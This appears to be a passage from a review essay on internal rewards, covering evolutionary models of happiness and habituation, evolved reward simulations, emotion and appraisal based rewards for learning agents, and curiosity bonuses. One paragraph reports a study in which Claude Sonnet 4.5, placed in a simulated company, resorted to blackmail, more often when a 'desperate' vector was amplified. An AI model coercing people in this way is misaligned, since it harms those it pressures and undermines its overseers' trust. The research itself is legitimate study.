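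They concede that no real animal uses a single rule for all evidence. Their argument depends only on the weaker claim that animals have fewer ways of weighing evidence than there are kinds of situation, which is hard to deny. In this model, more knowledge usually reduces the role for intermediate desires, and complete knowledge removes it, but the decline isn't steady. In one pair of situations with the same average p, the best y falls from 3/8 to 1/8 when p varies more, which makes seeing p more informative. In another pair, the agent needs a correction only in the situation where its information is more valuable.

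### Rayo and Becker on comparison and habit

Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, a draft of an article published in 2007, study an agent with a different weakness. Their forager knows how much fruit each course of action is likely to yield, but the signal that guides it, which they call happiness, is limited. Happiness is bounded, say between 0 and 1, and the forager can't tell two actions apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some small threshold. They model natural selection as a designer who chooses how much happiness each harvest brings.

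Both limits are needed. If the forager could detect even the smallest difference, every signal that rose with the harvest would work equally well. Without upper and lower limits on happiness, selection could make the signal rise so steeply that the forager noticed every difference in the harvest. With both limits, the signal can be steep only over a narrow range, so the question is where to put that range.

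Suppose a forager's best route through the forest yields 10 fruits on average and a slightly worse one yields 9. Luck makes each route's harvest vary along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the forager can't detect differences in expected happiness below 0.05. If happiness rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 fruits, the routes differ in expected happiness by only 0.01, so the forager can't tell which is better. If happiness is instead 0 for any harvest below 9.5 and 1 for any harvest above it, the better route makes the forager happy about 60% of the time and the worse one about 40%, a difference of about 0.2 that it can easily detect.

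I invented these numbers, but Rayo and Becker prove that the best signal has this all-or-nothing form. As the threshold shrinks, the step moves towards the average harvest from the best available action. The sharp step depends on the assumption that selection has as much information as the forager about which harvests are possible. If the forager knows more, the best signal rises more gradually.

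Now suppose a good season raises the two averages to 50 and 49. With the step still at 9.5, the forager is happy whichever route it takes, so the signal no longer helps it choose. The step has to move to about 49.5 to distinguish the routes again. This adjustment is habituation, which in Rayo and Becker's model serves to keep the signal sensitive to the choices the animal currently faces.

The best place for the step, the harvest above which the forager is happy, depends on what predicts the harvest. In the simplest case, good and bad conditions carry over from one period to the next, so the last harvest is the best predictor and the forager is happy only when it exceeds that harvest. If neighbours share the same weather, their average harvest shows how much of the forager's own result was due to the weather, so the step should rise and fall with that average. When both apply, happiness depends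 on whether the forager's harvest has grown by more than its neighbours' average has. A neighbour's lasting success therefore hurts the forager for only one period, even if the forager never catches up.

A reward like this is useful only for ranking the actions available now, because it barely tracks fitness in absolute terms. In Rayo and Becker's examples, a harvest of 10 in a poor year can bring the forager more happiness than a harvest of 45 in a good one, and the forager is on average no happier in good years than in bad ones. Dubey and colleagues' agents benefited from comparing rewards with expectations and aspirations partly because the comparison made them explore. Rayo and Becker's forager already knows the odds and has nothing to explore, so their model gives a separate reason for the same kind of reward.

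Habituation creates a problem if a forager can foresee it, because the forager may get more reward overall by gathering less today so that tomorrow's harvest feels better. Rayo and Becker suggest that animals may be unaware of the effect, or that the step may depend on what conditions allow rather than on what the animal gathered. *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) proposes instead that the utility that guides a choice differs from the utility the agent later experiences. This would explain why people routinely overestimate how much an outcome will affect their happiness.

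### Simulations in which the reward evolves

The economists calculate the expected outcome of evolution without simulating the process. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman built a simulated world with no designer-written reward or fitness function. Agents search for plants, avoid carnivores and shelter in trees, and they die when they run out of energy or health. Those with enough energy reproduce.

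Each agent has two small neural networks. The action network selects the agent's moves, and the evaluation network rates its current situation. Both start with inherited weights. After each move, the agent compares its new rating with the previous one. A rise makes the action network more likely to repeat the move, and a fall makes it less likely. The action network learns throughout the agent's life, while the evaluation network never changes and acts as an inborn set of goals. An agent that inherits a preference for being near plants will learn to approach them, while one that inherits a preference for being near carnivores will probably die before it can reproduce.

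Ackley and Littman compared agents that both learned and evolved with agents that did only one, agents with fixed random weights, and agents that walked at random. The populations with both learning and evolution outlived the others, but the 1991 paper reported no statistical tests and omitted many of the settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulated world and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps per run. They also tested agents that used short lists of adjustable rules instead of neural networks. The table gives the average number of steps before the whole population died out.

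| Agents | Neural networks | Lists of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | not tested |

Populations that walked at random lasted 864 steps. Learning and evolution together did best with both designs, as in 1991. However, the evolved goals seem to account for only a small part of the advantage. The learning-only agents inherited nothing, so selection can't have improved their evaluation networks, yet with neural networks they outlasted the fixed agents by 109 steps. Evolution added only 61 more, and some of those may have come from inheriting better actions rather than better goals. With lists of rules, evolution added 128 steps. Most populations also died out within the 2,000 steps, which left little time for good goals to evolve.

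Ackley and Littman's world also made the right goals fairly easy to find. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that the evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, the two quantities that determined which agents died and which reproduced. They built worlds without this clue. In one, the agent sees a row of four binary digits, with no indication of which features matter, and each action flips one digit. Its fitness rises by 1 in any state with two 1s, falls by 1 in any state with three or four, and otherwise stays the same.

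In some of these worlds, populations still evolved internal rewards accurate enough for learning to raise fitness. The rewards were also systematically wrong, often in ways that helped. Some errors exploited regularities in the world or made its important features easier to learn, and others encoded a good strategy directly. This fits Samuelson and Swinkels' argument that the best desire corrects the agent's mistakes, even if it doesn't measure fitness accurately. But evolution did not produce useful learning in every world, and the results depended heavily on the world and the agents' design.

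An obvious reward can also work against reproduction. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that chose when to mate and learned from a reward based on energy. As they learned, the agents lost interest in mating. Energy keeps an individual alive, but an agent rewarded only for energy has no incentive to reproduce. When the researchers also rewarded every mating, the agents no longer lost interest, and learning kept alive populations that would have died out under evolution alone.

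Inherited rewards of this kind can change only between generations. Bailey (2024) tested an algorithm that also updates rewards as agents learn and form expectations. In a simulated ecosystem, the population gave up an originally rewarding behaviour once that behaviour threatened the population's survival.

### Rewarding fitness directly

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, take the opposite approach and try to make the reward match fitness as closely as possible. Biologists count the success of an animal's relatives as part of its own genetic success, because relatives carry many of the same genes. Rosseau and colleagues give each agent a string of artificial genes and pay it

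r*ᵢ = rᵢ + Σ h(i, j) rⱼ

where rᵢ is agent i's own payoff, the sum runs over the other agents j, and h(i, j) is the fraction of genes that i and j share.

They tested this reward on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can give up a payoff of c to give the other a larger payoff of b. A selfish player never helps. Under the new reward, helping is worthwhile when h × b is greater than c, which is Hamilton's rule, the standard biological condition for helping relatives. If c is 1 and b is 2, an agent should help partners that share at least four of its six genes, since h is then at least 4/6 and h × b is at least 1.33. In a population of 64 agents, one for each possible combination of six two-valued genes, the agents learned to help roughly as the rule predicts. With ordinary selfish rewards, they all learned not to help.

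The result doesn't contradict the economists, because the experiment leaves out the difficulties they describe. The payoff arrives immediately after each game, the same situation repeats many times, and the agents don't look ahead. They never have to work out how a meal affects their descendants or learn from having two or three offspring. Although the paper calls the payoffs fitness, no agent reproduces or dies, and Rosseau and colleagues leave evolving populations to later work.

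They describe a harder test by Abrantes and colleagues, who used a related evolutionary reward in populations that grew and shrank. Those agents learned to survive and reproduce. So rewarding fitness directly can work in at least some simulated worlds, though this doesn't show that it works better than rewarding a well-chosen proxy.

### What biologists dispute

All these models assume some relation between reward and fitness, usually that more reward means more fitness, so an animal that maximises reward also maximises fitness. Teichmann, Alonso and Broom warn in *A Reward-driven Model of Darwinian Fitness* that this can't be taken for granted. They cite the psychologist John Staddon, who argued that the success of learning from rewards can mislead observers into thinking that animals simply optimise them.

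Teichmann and colleagues try to work out the relationship from an animal's circumstances. They assume that a predator and its prey have reached a stable balance, in which the energy the predator gains from prey exactly equals what it uses for metabolism and behaviour, including reproduction. If a predator uses 10 units a day and catches five prey, each must provide 2 units. The required value rises when prey is rare, toxic or slow to handle. This method can estimate what a reward is worth, but only if the balance exists. The model also measures fitness as energy rather than surviving offspring, and Griffioen and colleagues' agents show that the two can differ widely.

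Many biologists explain behaviour without internal rewards. As Robson notes, they usually ask which behaviour would be best for fitness and predict that animals will show it, whatever the animals want. Foraging theory is closer to the economists' approach, since it treats an animal as maximising its rate of energy gain. One of its best-known results is that an animal should leave a patch of food when the yield there falls to the best average rate the animal could achieve across the habitat. Critics object that the animal cannot know this average, but defenders reply that it can learn the average with a simple rule of thumb.

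Some birds seem to learn this well. In a 1978 experiment by John Krebs and colleagues, great tits chose between two sources of food without knowing how likely each was to provide any. They gave up some food early to find out which was better, and came within 5% of the highest possible return. Food is a good reward for this sort of learning because a bird can sample it many times in a day, which it can't do with offspring. But the experiment doesn't show whether the birds maximised an internal quantity or followed a rule that happened to suit the task.

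The philosopher Jack Vromen doubts that such behaviour supports a general theory of desire. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen (2003) argues that Robson ignores relevant ideas from other evolutionary theorists when explaining how humans came to have inborn utilities and the ability to choose flexibly based on them. He argues that taking those ideas seriously leads to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

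## The view that emotions supply good internal rewards

The economists' models explain why an animal should want things other than descendants, but the designer of an artificial agent still has to choose what to reward. Some computer scientists use emotion as a guide. Fear, joy and boredom accompany events that matter to an animal, and natural selection has shaped them over a very long time. If emotions direct animals' behavior well, the evaluations behind them might also make good rewards for artificial agents.

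### Emotion as evaluation

Psychologists disagree about what an emotion is. Some list between 2 and 18 basic emotions, such as fear, anger and disgust. Others place every emotion on a few scales, such as unpleasant to pleasant and calm to aroused. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveys 52 papers on learning agents with simulated emotions and finds uses for both ideas, but a third idea, appraisal theory, has the closest link to internal reward.

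In this theory, an emotion results from judgements, or appraisals, about an event. A person might judge how new the event is, whether it helps or harms their goals, who caused it and how well they can cope with it. Anger follows when someone judges that an event harms their goals, that another person is responsible and that they have some power to respond. People can judge the same event differently. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, point out that one event can frighten one person, excite another and leave a third indifferent.

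Appraisals appeal to designers because they don't depend on any particular resource. A reward for berries is useless in a field without berries, but events can be new or hard to control anywhere. Moerland and colleagues describe an appraisal mathematically as a function of the agent's history and its learned model of the world, regardless of what the current state contains. A program can therefore compute the same appraisals in a forest or a maze.

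The biological argument is that people do badly without emotions. The neurologist Antonio Damasio found that patients whose brain damage impaired their emotional processing failed at work and in their social lives, and other studies link such damage to trouble with planning and with learning what to avoid. But emotion could help people by directing their attention or making them run away, without serving as a reward. Moerland and colleagues think that appraisal theory describes the structure of emotions well but explains little about where appraisals come from or how they relate to evolution. Only experiments with agents can show whether appraisals make good rewards.

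### Four appraisals in one reward

In 2011 Pedro Sequeira, Francisco Melo and Ana Paiva, computer scientists in Lisbon, published such an experiment in *Emotion-based Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They used Singh and colleagues' framework and built their candidate rewards from four appraisals.

| Appraisal | How the agent computes it | When it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, N | falls as the number of visits rises | the agent has rarely been in this situation |
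| Motivation, M | 1/(1 + d), where d is the estimated distance to the goal | the goal is near |
| Control, C | 1 − N | the agent knows the situation well |
| Valence, V | current reward divided by learned value | the reward is large compared with what the agent expects in the long run |

The agent's reward is a weighted sum of these four numbers and the fitness-based reward, r:

reward = w₁N + w₂M + w₃C + w₄V + w₅r

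The designer searches for the weights. If w₅ is 1 and the other weights are 0, the agent has only the fitness-based reward, so the search includes the standard agent.

The vole that lives three steps from its bramble receives a fitness-based reward of 0 at the burrow, on the path and at the hedge, and 1 when it eats. The motivation feature gives it 1/4 at the burrow, 1/3 on the path, 1/2 at the hedge and 1 at the bramble. This reward rises with each step towards the bramble, provided that the vole already knows where the bramble is and can estimate the distance.

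Sequeira and colleagues tuned the weights separately for each of four foraging scenarios in which the agent could see only part of its surroundings. The table compares the fitness of agents with the best weights to that of agents with only the fitness-based reward.

| Foraging scenario | Best weighted reward | Fitness-based reward only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,203.5 | 334.2 | 15.6 |
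| Second | 1,902.2 | 135.9 | 14.0 |
| Third | 1,020.8 | 25.4 | 40.2 |
| Fourth | 87,925.7 | 87,890.8 | 1.0004 |

The gains in the first three scenarios are large, but it is less clear that emotion explains them. One of the four appraisals is redundant. Because control is 1 − N, the novelty and control terms add up to

w₁N + w₃(1 − N) = (w₁ − w₃)N + w₃

The last w₃ is the same on every step, so only the difference between the two weights affects which behaviour is best in the long run. An agent with weights of 0.5 for novelty and 0.2 for control has the same best behaviour as one with 0.3 for novelty and none for control. The constant can still affect early learning, as the small penalty for hunger did in the boxes experiment, but that has nothing to do with a sense of control. In effect, the search had three appraisals to work with, because "novelty" and "control" together act as a single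 bonus or penalty for visiting unfamiliar places.

The motivation feature raises a different problem because it contains information that the standard agent lacks. To compute d, the agent needs to know which state is the goal and plan a route to it through its model. An agent that receives distance information at every step should learn faster than one that gets no feedback until it catches its prey. A fairer comparison would give the standard agent the same distance through potential-based shaping. Also, if prey reappears far away after each capture, an agent can collect more of the motivation bonus by waiting beside its prey than by catching it, so the feature's weight has to be small enough to prevent this.

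In the fourth scenario, the search gained 34.9 points on a base of nearly 88,000, or 0.04%. The standard agent was already doing about as well as any reward in the set allowed, and a difference this small could easily be due to luck in the search. The result fits the argument that proxies help agents that have something to overcome, but it doesn't support the stronger idea that emotions improve rewards in general.

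In *Learning by Appraising*, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2014) tested the four appraisals again in several foraging scenarios. Agents with tuned weights again outperformed standard agents, particularly where limited perception caused problems. The researchers present this as support for emotions as a source of robust, general-purpose rewards. The results support Singh and colleagues at least as well, since they predicted that limited agents would benefit from any suitable proxy.

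### A search without a theory of emotion

A designer who builds a reward from psychological features will end up with a psychological reward, even if another kind would have been better. A stronger test is to search for rewards without using psychological features, then check whether the results resemble them. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva published a full account of such a test online in 2014 and in a journal in 2015, and they summarise it in *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2016).

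They used genetic programming, a search method that evolves formulas. It starts with random reward formulas built from quantities the agent records during its life, such as how often it has visited a state, the value it has learned for an action and its estimated distance to a goal. Each formula supplies the reward for an agent, which forages until its life ends, and its fitness is the total value of the prey it catches. The best formulas carry over to the next generation. The others change through mutation, which alters part of a formula at random, and crossover, which swaps parts between formulas. This repeats until fitness stops improving.

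One of the foraging worlds was based on Singh and colleagues' hunger and thirst experiment. In another, a fence stood between the agent and its prey, and each crossing took more attempts than the last, up to a limit of 30. In others, the value of each kind of prey changed with the season. The agents learned by prioritised sweeping, which uses a learned model to update the most outdated estimates first.

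Sequeira and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of general signals from which they could rebuild the winning formulas as weighted sums, leaving out constants. They found five:

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Fitness | the fitness-based reward the agent expects from an action |
| Value | the long-term value of the action, Q(s, a) |
| Advantage | the value of the action compared with the best one available, Q(s, a) − max Q(s, b) |
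| Predictability | the probability that the action leads to the state that follows |
| Novelty | how new the state is, given what the agent has seen before |

The first of these is the fitness-based reward itself, so the search found four proxies. The search was not set up to imitate emotions, which makes this better evidence than the 2011 experiment.

To test whether the signals were useful elsewhere, Sequeira and colleagues built environments based on the game Pac-Man, much larger and more complex than the foraging worlds. In some, a ghost guarded the central cell, which Pac-Man had to reach to complete most of the scenarios. They defined the reward as a weighted sum of the five signals and searched for good weights by drawing them at random. The best combinations led to higher fitness than the fitness-based reward and helped make up for Pac-Man's limited perception. They judged statistical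 significance with unpaired t-tests.

Sequeira and colleagues searched for new weights in the Pac-Man environments, so their result shows that the same five signals can be useful in a new world once someone has found the right weights for it, but doesn't test whether the weighted reward itself transfers. The comparison with the standard agent also favours the five signals. One of them is the fitness-based reward, so a thorough search over the weights can always match the standard agent, and the other four signals give it many chances to do better. A more demanding test would compare them with five other signals, chosen at random from the quantities a learning agent records and tuned with equal effort.

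As a last step, Sequeira and colleagues compared the signals with five major dimensions from the psychological literature on appraisal (novelty, intrinsic pleasantness, motivational basis, power and coping, and a social dimension) and found that the signals behaved in ways that resembled human appraisals. The social dimension requires other agents, and the same group had explored it separately in *Emerging Social Awareness*, a 2011 study of several learners sharing resources, where the rewards included information about whether an agent was being considerate to the others.

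The resemblance means less if it was likely to appear anyway. Genetic programming could only combine the quantities it received, which were mostly counts, values and distances. Almost any useful combination would have measured something like familiarity, expected benefit or progress, and the major appraisal dimensions are broad enough to cover all three. The researchers also made the comparison themselves, after seeing the signals. Their results could mean that evolution and genetic programming found similar solutions, but they are equally consistent with the idea that psychologists and computer scientists have been describing the same basic requirements of any agent that learns from consequences.

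### Reward as relief from need

Emotions may instead owe their usefulness to the body. In 2011 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin turned Hull's idea of reward as relief from bodily need into a formula. Moerland and colleagues describe the general model, in which the agent has internal variables such as energy and water, each with a set point. Its overall drive, D, is its distance from the set points:

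D = θ₁|h₁* − h₁| + θ₂|h₂* − h₂| + …

Here h₁ is the current level of the first variable, h₁* is its set point and θ₁ is its importance. The reward for a step is the amount by which drive falls:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose a vole's energy has a set point of 10, its water level is ideal and each berry adds 2 units of energy. If its energy is 6, a berry reduces the distance to the set point from 4 to 2 and earns a reward of 2. If its energy is 9, a berry takes it to 11, which is just as far from the set point, so the reward is 0. If its energy is already 10, a berry takes it 2 units past the set point and the reward is −2. The reward for a berry depends on the vole's internal state, as the reward for food did for the rats in the alley.

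The reward also depends on how the designer measures distance. Keramati and Gutkin's model can use straight-line distance, which combines needs like the sides of a right-angled triangle. If the vole is 4 units short of energy and 3 short of water, its drive is √(16 + 9) = 5. A berry lowers the drive to √(4 + 9), or about 3.6, for a reward of about 1.4. The same berry gives a reward of 2 to a vole that isn't thirsty. Thirst therefore makes eating less rewarding under this measure, but makes no difference under the simple sum.

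Rewarding relief might seem to encourage an agent to make itself hungry so that it can enjoy eating. Discounting prevents this. If D₀ is the agent's drive now and D₁, D₂ and so on are its later drives, a little algebra shows that its total discounted reward is

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it maximises reward by keeping its future needs as low as possible, with the near future counting most. If it deliberately goes hungry, it loses more reward than it regains from the meal. Rewarding relief therefore has the same effect as penalising the agent slightly for its needs at every step, much like the penalty for thirst that Singh and colleagues found through their search.

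Researchers have added emotions to such systems in several ways. Sandra Gadanho and John Hallam built a learning robot in the late 1990s whose internal variables included hunger, pain from collisions, and restlessness when it made no progress. They derived its fear from collisions, its anger from high restlessness, and its sadness from low energy. Other researchers call an agent happy when its overall well-being rises and unhappy when it falls, which is the same as the drive formula.

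Need is a sensible basis for reward in a robot that has to recharge itself. But someone must still choose the variables, set points and weights, and a well-fed agent doesn't necessarily have high fitness. Griffioen and colleagues' agents, for example, lost interest in mating. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (Tiwari, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system, in which signals modelled on emotion regulate the whole learning process the way a body regulates its temperature. Tiwari hypothesises that such agents will learn from less experience and adapt better to change than agents trained with standard methods.

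### Feelings in a maze

Robert Marinier and John Laird, who worked on Soar, a general architecture for intelligent agents, made the most direct attempt to use emotion as reward. Their 2008 agent appraised each situation on many of the dimensions in Klaus Scherer's appraisal theory, including suddenness, relevance, pleasantness, the probability of an outcome, how far events departed from expectation, and the agent's control and power. The agent combined its current emotion with a slower-changing mood to produce a feeling. Its reward was the strength of that feeling, positive or negative.

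The agent with feelings learned its way through a maze faster than a standard agent. This is less surprising given how it computed several of the appraisals, as described by Moerland and colleagues. Relevance was high when the goal was near, pleasantness when no obstacle stood in the way, and suddenness when the agent hadn't visited a place for a long time. A standard agent gets no reward until it reaches the exit, whereas this one received information about distance, walls and recent visits at every step. The 2011 foraging study has the same weakness.

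### Emotion as a by-product of learning

Joost Broekens reverses the relation between emotion and reward in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018). He holds that emotions are what the processing of reward looks like from the inside, and that a learning agent already has the quantities that underlie them. Moerland and colleagues note a precedent from 1982, when Stevo Bozinovski defined an agent's emotion about an action as the total reward it expected from that action, and so arrived at a forerunner of Q-learning.

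In Broekens's theory, a positive prediction error is joy and a negative one is distress. If the vole's learning rate is 0.5 and it starts with no expectations, its first three berries produce errors of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so its joy fades as the berry becomes familiar. Its estimate for eating at the bramble is then 0.875. If the bramble is bare on the next visit, the error is −0.875, and if it is bare again, the error is about −0.44.

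Fear and hope are prediction errors that an agent computes while imagining the future. Broekens describes a six-year-old boy happily climbing rocks and, on another occasion, his mother gripping him at the edge of a ravine. The rocks were more dangerous, but only the mother at the ravine was afraid. Unlike the boy, she could imagine him falling and how much worse her situation would then be. Fear in this sense requires a model of what leads to what, so a purely model-free learner could have joy and distress but not fear.

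An earlier version of the theory, in *Emergent dynamics of joy, distress, hope and fear in reinforcement learning agents*, derives hope and fear from the learned value of the current state, which needs no model. Its simulated agents reproduced several findings about human and animal emotion. Joy and distress appeared before hope and fear, as they do in infants. Joy also weakened with repetition, and fear faded when the danger no longer followed. The signals therefore rise and fall roughly as emotions do, but this doesn't show that they are emotions, since many quantities in a learning program shrink with repetition.

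If Broekens is right, a designer gains nothing by adding emotions to the reward, because the agent has already used them to learn. Broekens writes of the mother at the ravine, "It is not the fear that drives the behavior." In this account, she acts on a change in her expectations, and her fear expresses that change.

Dubey and colleagues' work on happiness complicates this conclusion. Their agents' reward includes a term, r − Q, that compares reward with expectation. This term closely resembles the prediction error and, like it, fades as an agent gets used to its good fortune. So a by-product of learning can also be a useful part of the reward. But Dubey and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to exploration, and Rayo and Becker attribute a similar one to limited perception. Neither model gives a reason to think that such comparisons work because they are emotions.

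Emotion can also influence an agent without changing its reward. It can become part of what the agent perceives, adjust settings such as the learning rate, or affect the choice of action directly. Broekens, in *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, gives fear as an example. Fear makes an animal flee or freeze at once, and freezing gives it time to take in more information. A reward can only make the agent more or less likely to do something in future, so a program that uses fear as a penalty leaves out the immediate response that saves an animal from a predator.

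### Recent work on agents and language models

Emotion remains a niche source of rewards. *Artificial Emotion (2025)*, a survey of attempts to build emotion into AI, calls defining affective rewards "a central challenge". *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation (2026)* counts the genetic programming study among the main demonstrations that appraisals can improve learning. It also describes a newer framework for systems that adapt to their users, in which the reward weighs short-term engagement against long-term well-being. It criticizes the framework for using the same weights in every situation, even if an automatic search has chosen them. Emotions plausibly help people change their priorities as circumstances change, which fixed weights can't do.

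*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents (2026)* uses appraisals to imitate mental disorders. Its agents compute six appraisals, each between 0 and 1, and feed them to the component that estimates value. Only the agents meant to resemble anxiety and mania also have appraisals in their reward. The anxious agents are penalised when their coping potential, or sense of control, is low, and the manic agents are penalised when it is high. The same appraisal can therefore push an agent towards opposite problems, and a designer can't tell whether to reward control, or by how much, just from knowing that it matters in human emotion.

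Researchers have found representations of emotion inside large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each about a character who felt that emotion. For each word, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them a vector for each emotion, which is a direction in the model's internal activity.

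They then tested whether the vectors affect what the model does. The model repeatedly chose between two activities from a set of 64, which ranged from formatting tables to defrauding elderly people, and the researchers turned its choices into ratings like those of chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Goldenberg and Gross describe a more worrying result from the same study, in which the model was placed in a simulated company and could resort to blackmail. It did so 22% of the time normally, 72% when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and never when they did the reverse.

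These vectors are learned internal states, not reward signals. The model acquired them while learning to predict human writing, where it helps to know that a desperate character will behave differently from a calm one. Adding a vector changes the model's current behaviour, but it doesn't train the model as a reward would. Adding the "blissful" vector can also raise an activity's rating without the model ever trying to increase that vector. So the experiments show that representations of emotion can strongly influence behaviour, but they provide no evidence about whether emotions make good internal rewards.

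*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models (2026)* finds similar representations in nine much smaller models. Manipulating them changed the models' behaviour, even in a model with only 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models (2026)*, pushing a model towards joy produced fluent, cheerful text, while pushing it towards anger produced mostly garbled swearing. A direction in a model's activity may therefore only roughly match the emotion it is named after.

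Researchers also dispute whether the vectors should be called emotions at all. Sofroniew and colleagues call them "functional emotions" and make no claim that the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross object that an emotion does more than alter output. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, and they see no such reorganisation in the model. *Functional Emotion Without Character (2026)* adds that the model may have inherited the relations among emotion words from its training text. A state that followed the system's own history and circumstances would be better evidence. By that standard, the visit counter in a foraging agent has one advantage over the vectors because it records what has happened to the agent, though it is clearly not an emotion.

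### Whether the word "emotion" adds anything

Hoey and MacKinnon (2019), in *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit*, argue that appraisal features amount to standard bonuses for exploring and for exploiting existing knowledge, and that the rewards built from them generalise poorly. The formulas largely support the claim that these are standard bonuses. Novelty is a count of visits, which curiosity researchers use without mentioning emotion. Control is the same count inverted, motivation is an estimate of progress towards a goal, and valence is a rescaled reward. Many learning programs already compute the value, advantage and predictability signals from the genetic programming study. The Pac-Man results are more encouraging about generalisation than Hoey and MacKinnon suggest, though perhaps only for the signals and not for their weights.

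The emotional labels also don't determine the formulas. Broekens gives two definitions of control. One compares the value of the agent's current situation with that of the next. The other measures the agent's freedom of choice by comparing the best and worst situations it could enter next. Both are plausible, but neither follows from psychology. The papers that Moerland and colleagues compare add several more, including a high number of visits, an absence of obstacles and a high ratio of successes to failures. A vole that has spent a week at the bottom of a pit has high control if it is measured by visits, but low control if it is measured by the absence of obstacles. An experiment in which "control" improves learning is therefore evidence only for the formula it used. Another researcher's version might do nothing or make the agent worse.

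Shared tests would help separate good formulas from lucky ones, but Broekens complains that the field has none. Researchers invent similar tasks under different names without first repeating one another's results, even though small changes to a task can have large effects. Broekens wants standard scenarios in which psychologists already know how an emotion should behave, such as fear that fades when a danger has gone. Such tests could show that a signal resembles fear, but to find out whether it makes a good reward, a designer would need to compare appraisals with ordinary exploration bonuses and progress estimates, giving each the same information and the same amount of tuning.

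The best argument for describing internal rewards as emotions is that psychology makes finer distinctions than engineers usually do. Some appraisal theorists divide novelty into familiarity, suddenness and predictability. An owl that appears over the hedge every evening is familiar and predictable but still sudden, and an agent that only counts its visits to the hedge would miss the suddenness. Moerland and colleagues think such distinctions could give designers new features to try, and that computer scientists' formulas could help psychologists state their theories precisely. Emotional labels can also make a robot easier to understand, since people know what it means to be afraid. But an agent rewarded with 1/(1 + d), where d is a distance, will learn the same behaviour whether its designer calls the reward motivation or distance.

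## The view that curiosity can serve in any environment

When Sequeira and colleagues moved their appraisal-based agents to Pac-Man, they had to search for new weights. Researchers who favour curiosity hope to avoid that search by using a reward that an agent can compute from its own experience, with the same formula in every environment and no information about what the designer wants.

Supporters of this view usually take a baby as their model. Schmidhuber, in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, points out that a baby with no immediate needs still moves its eyes, fingers and tongue to see what happens, and later uses what it has learned to get food or warmth. According to *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, curiosity brings no immediate advantage but leads to skills that do. If so, curiosity could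 stand in for almost any fitness function that rewards knowledge and skill.

In practice, most researchers add curiosity to the fitness-based reward:

reward = e + βi

Here e is the fitness-based reward, i is the curiosity reward and β is its weight. In a video game, fitness is normally the final score and e is the points the agent gains at each step. In a bolder version of the view, the agent learns from i alone.

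### Visit counts

The simplest curiosity reward depends on how often the agent has been in a state:

i = 1/√N

If N includes the current visit, the reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

Counting fails in large worlds because almost nothing happens twice. A game screen on which a monster has moved by one pixel is technically a new state, so every screen would earn the full reward. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the count with an estimate. A program learns how probable each screen is, given all the screens so far. If it assigns a screen probability ρ now and would assign it ρ′ after seeing it once more, the estimated count is

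N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the agent has seen a screen twice in 100 steps. Then ρ is 2/100, ρ′ would be 3/101, and the formula gives exactly 2. The formula also works for a screen the agent has never seen. If that screen resembles familiar ones, the program gives it a fairly high probability, so its estimated count is above zero and its reward is smaller.

The test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that became the standard challenge for exploration. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to a door. After 50 million frames, an agent with the bonus had reached 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, compared with two for an agent without it.

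### Prediction error and the random television

In 1990, Schmidhuber built agents that learned to predict their world and received more reward the worse their predictions were:

i = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖²

Such an agent looks for whatever it doesn't yet understand. As its predictions improve, the reward fades and the agent moves on.

But some things never become predictable. Suppose a television shows a white screen (1) or a black screen (0) at random, with equal probability, at every step. If the agent predicts p, its expected squared error is ½(1 − p)² + ½p². The best prediction is 0.5, which always gives an error of 0.25, so the agent keeps earning a reward of 0.25 per step however long it watches.

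By contrast, a lamp that always comes on when the agent presses a switch gives less reward with each press. If the agent starts with a prediction of 0.5 and halves the gap each time, it receives 0.25, then 0.0625, then about 0.016, and the total never exceeds a third. Two steps of watching the television give 0.5, which is more than the lamp can ever give. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching television forever is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25, while a reward of 1 for reaching an exit 100 steps away is worth only 0.37.

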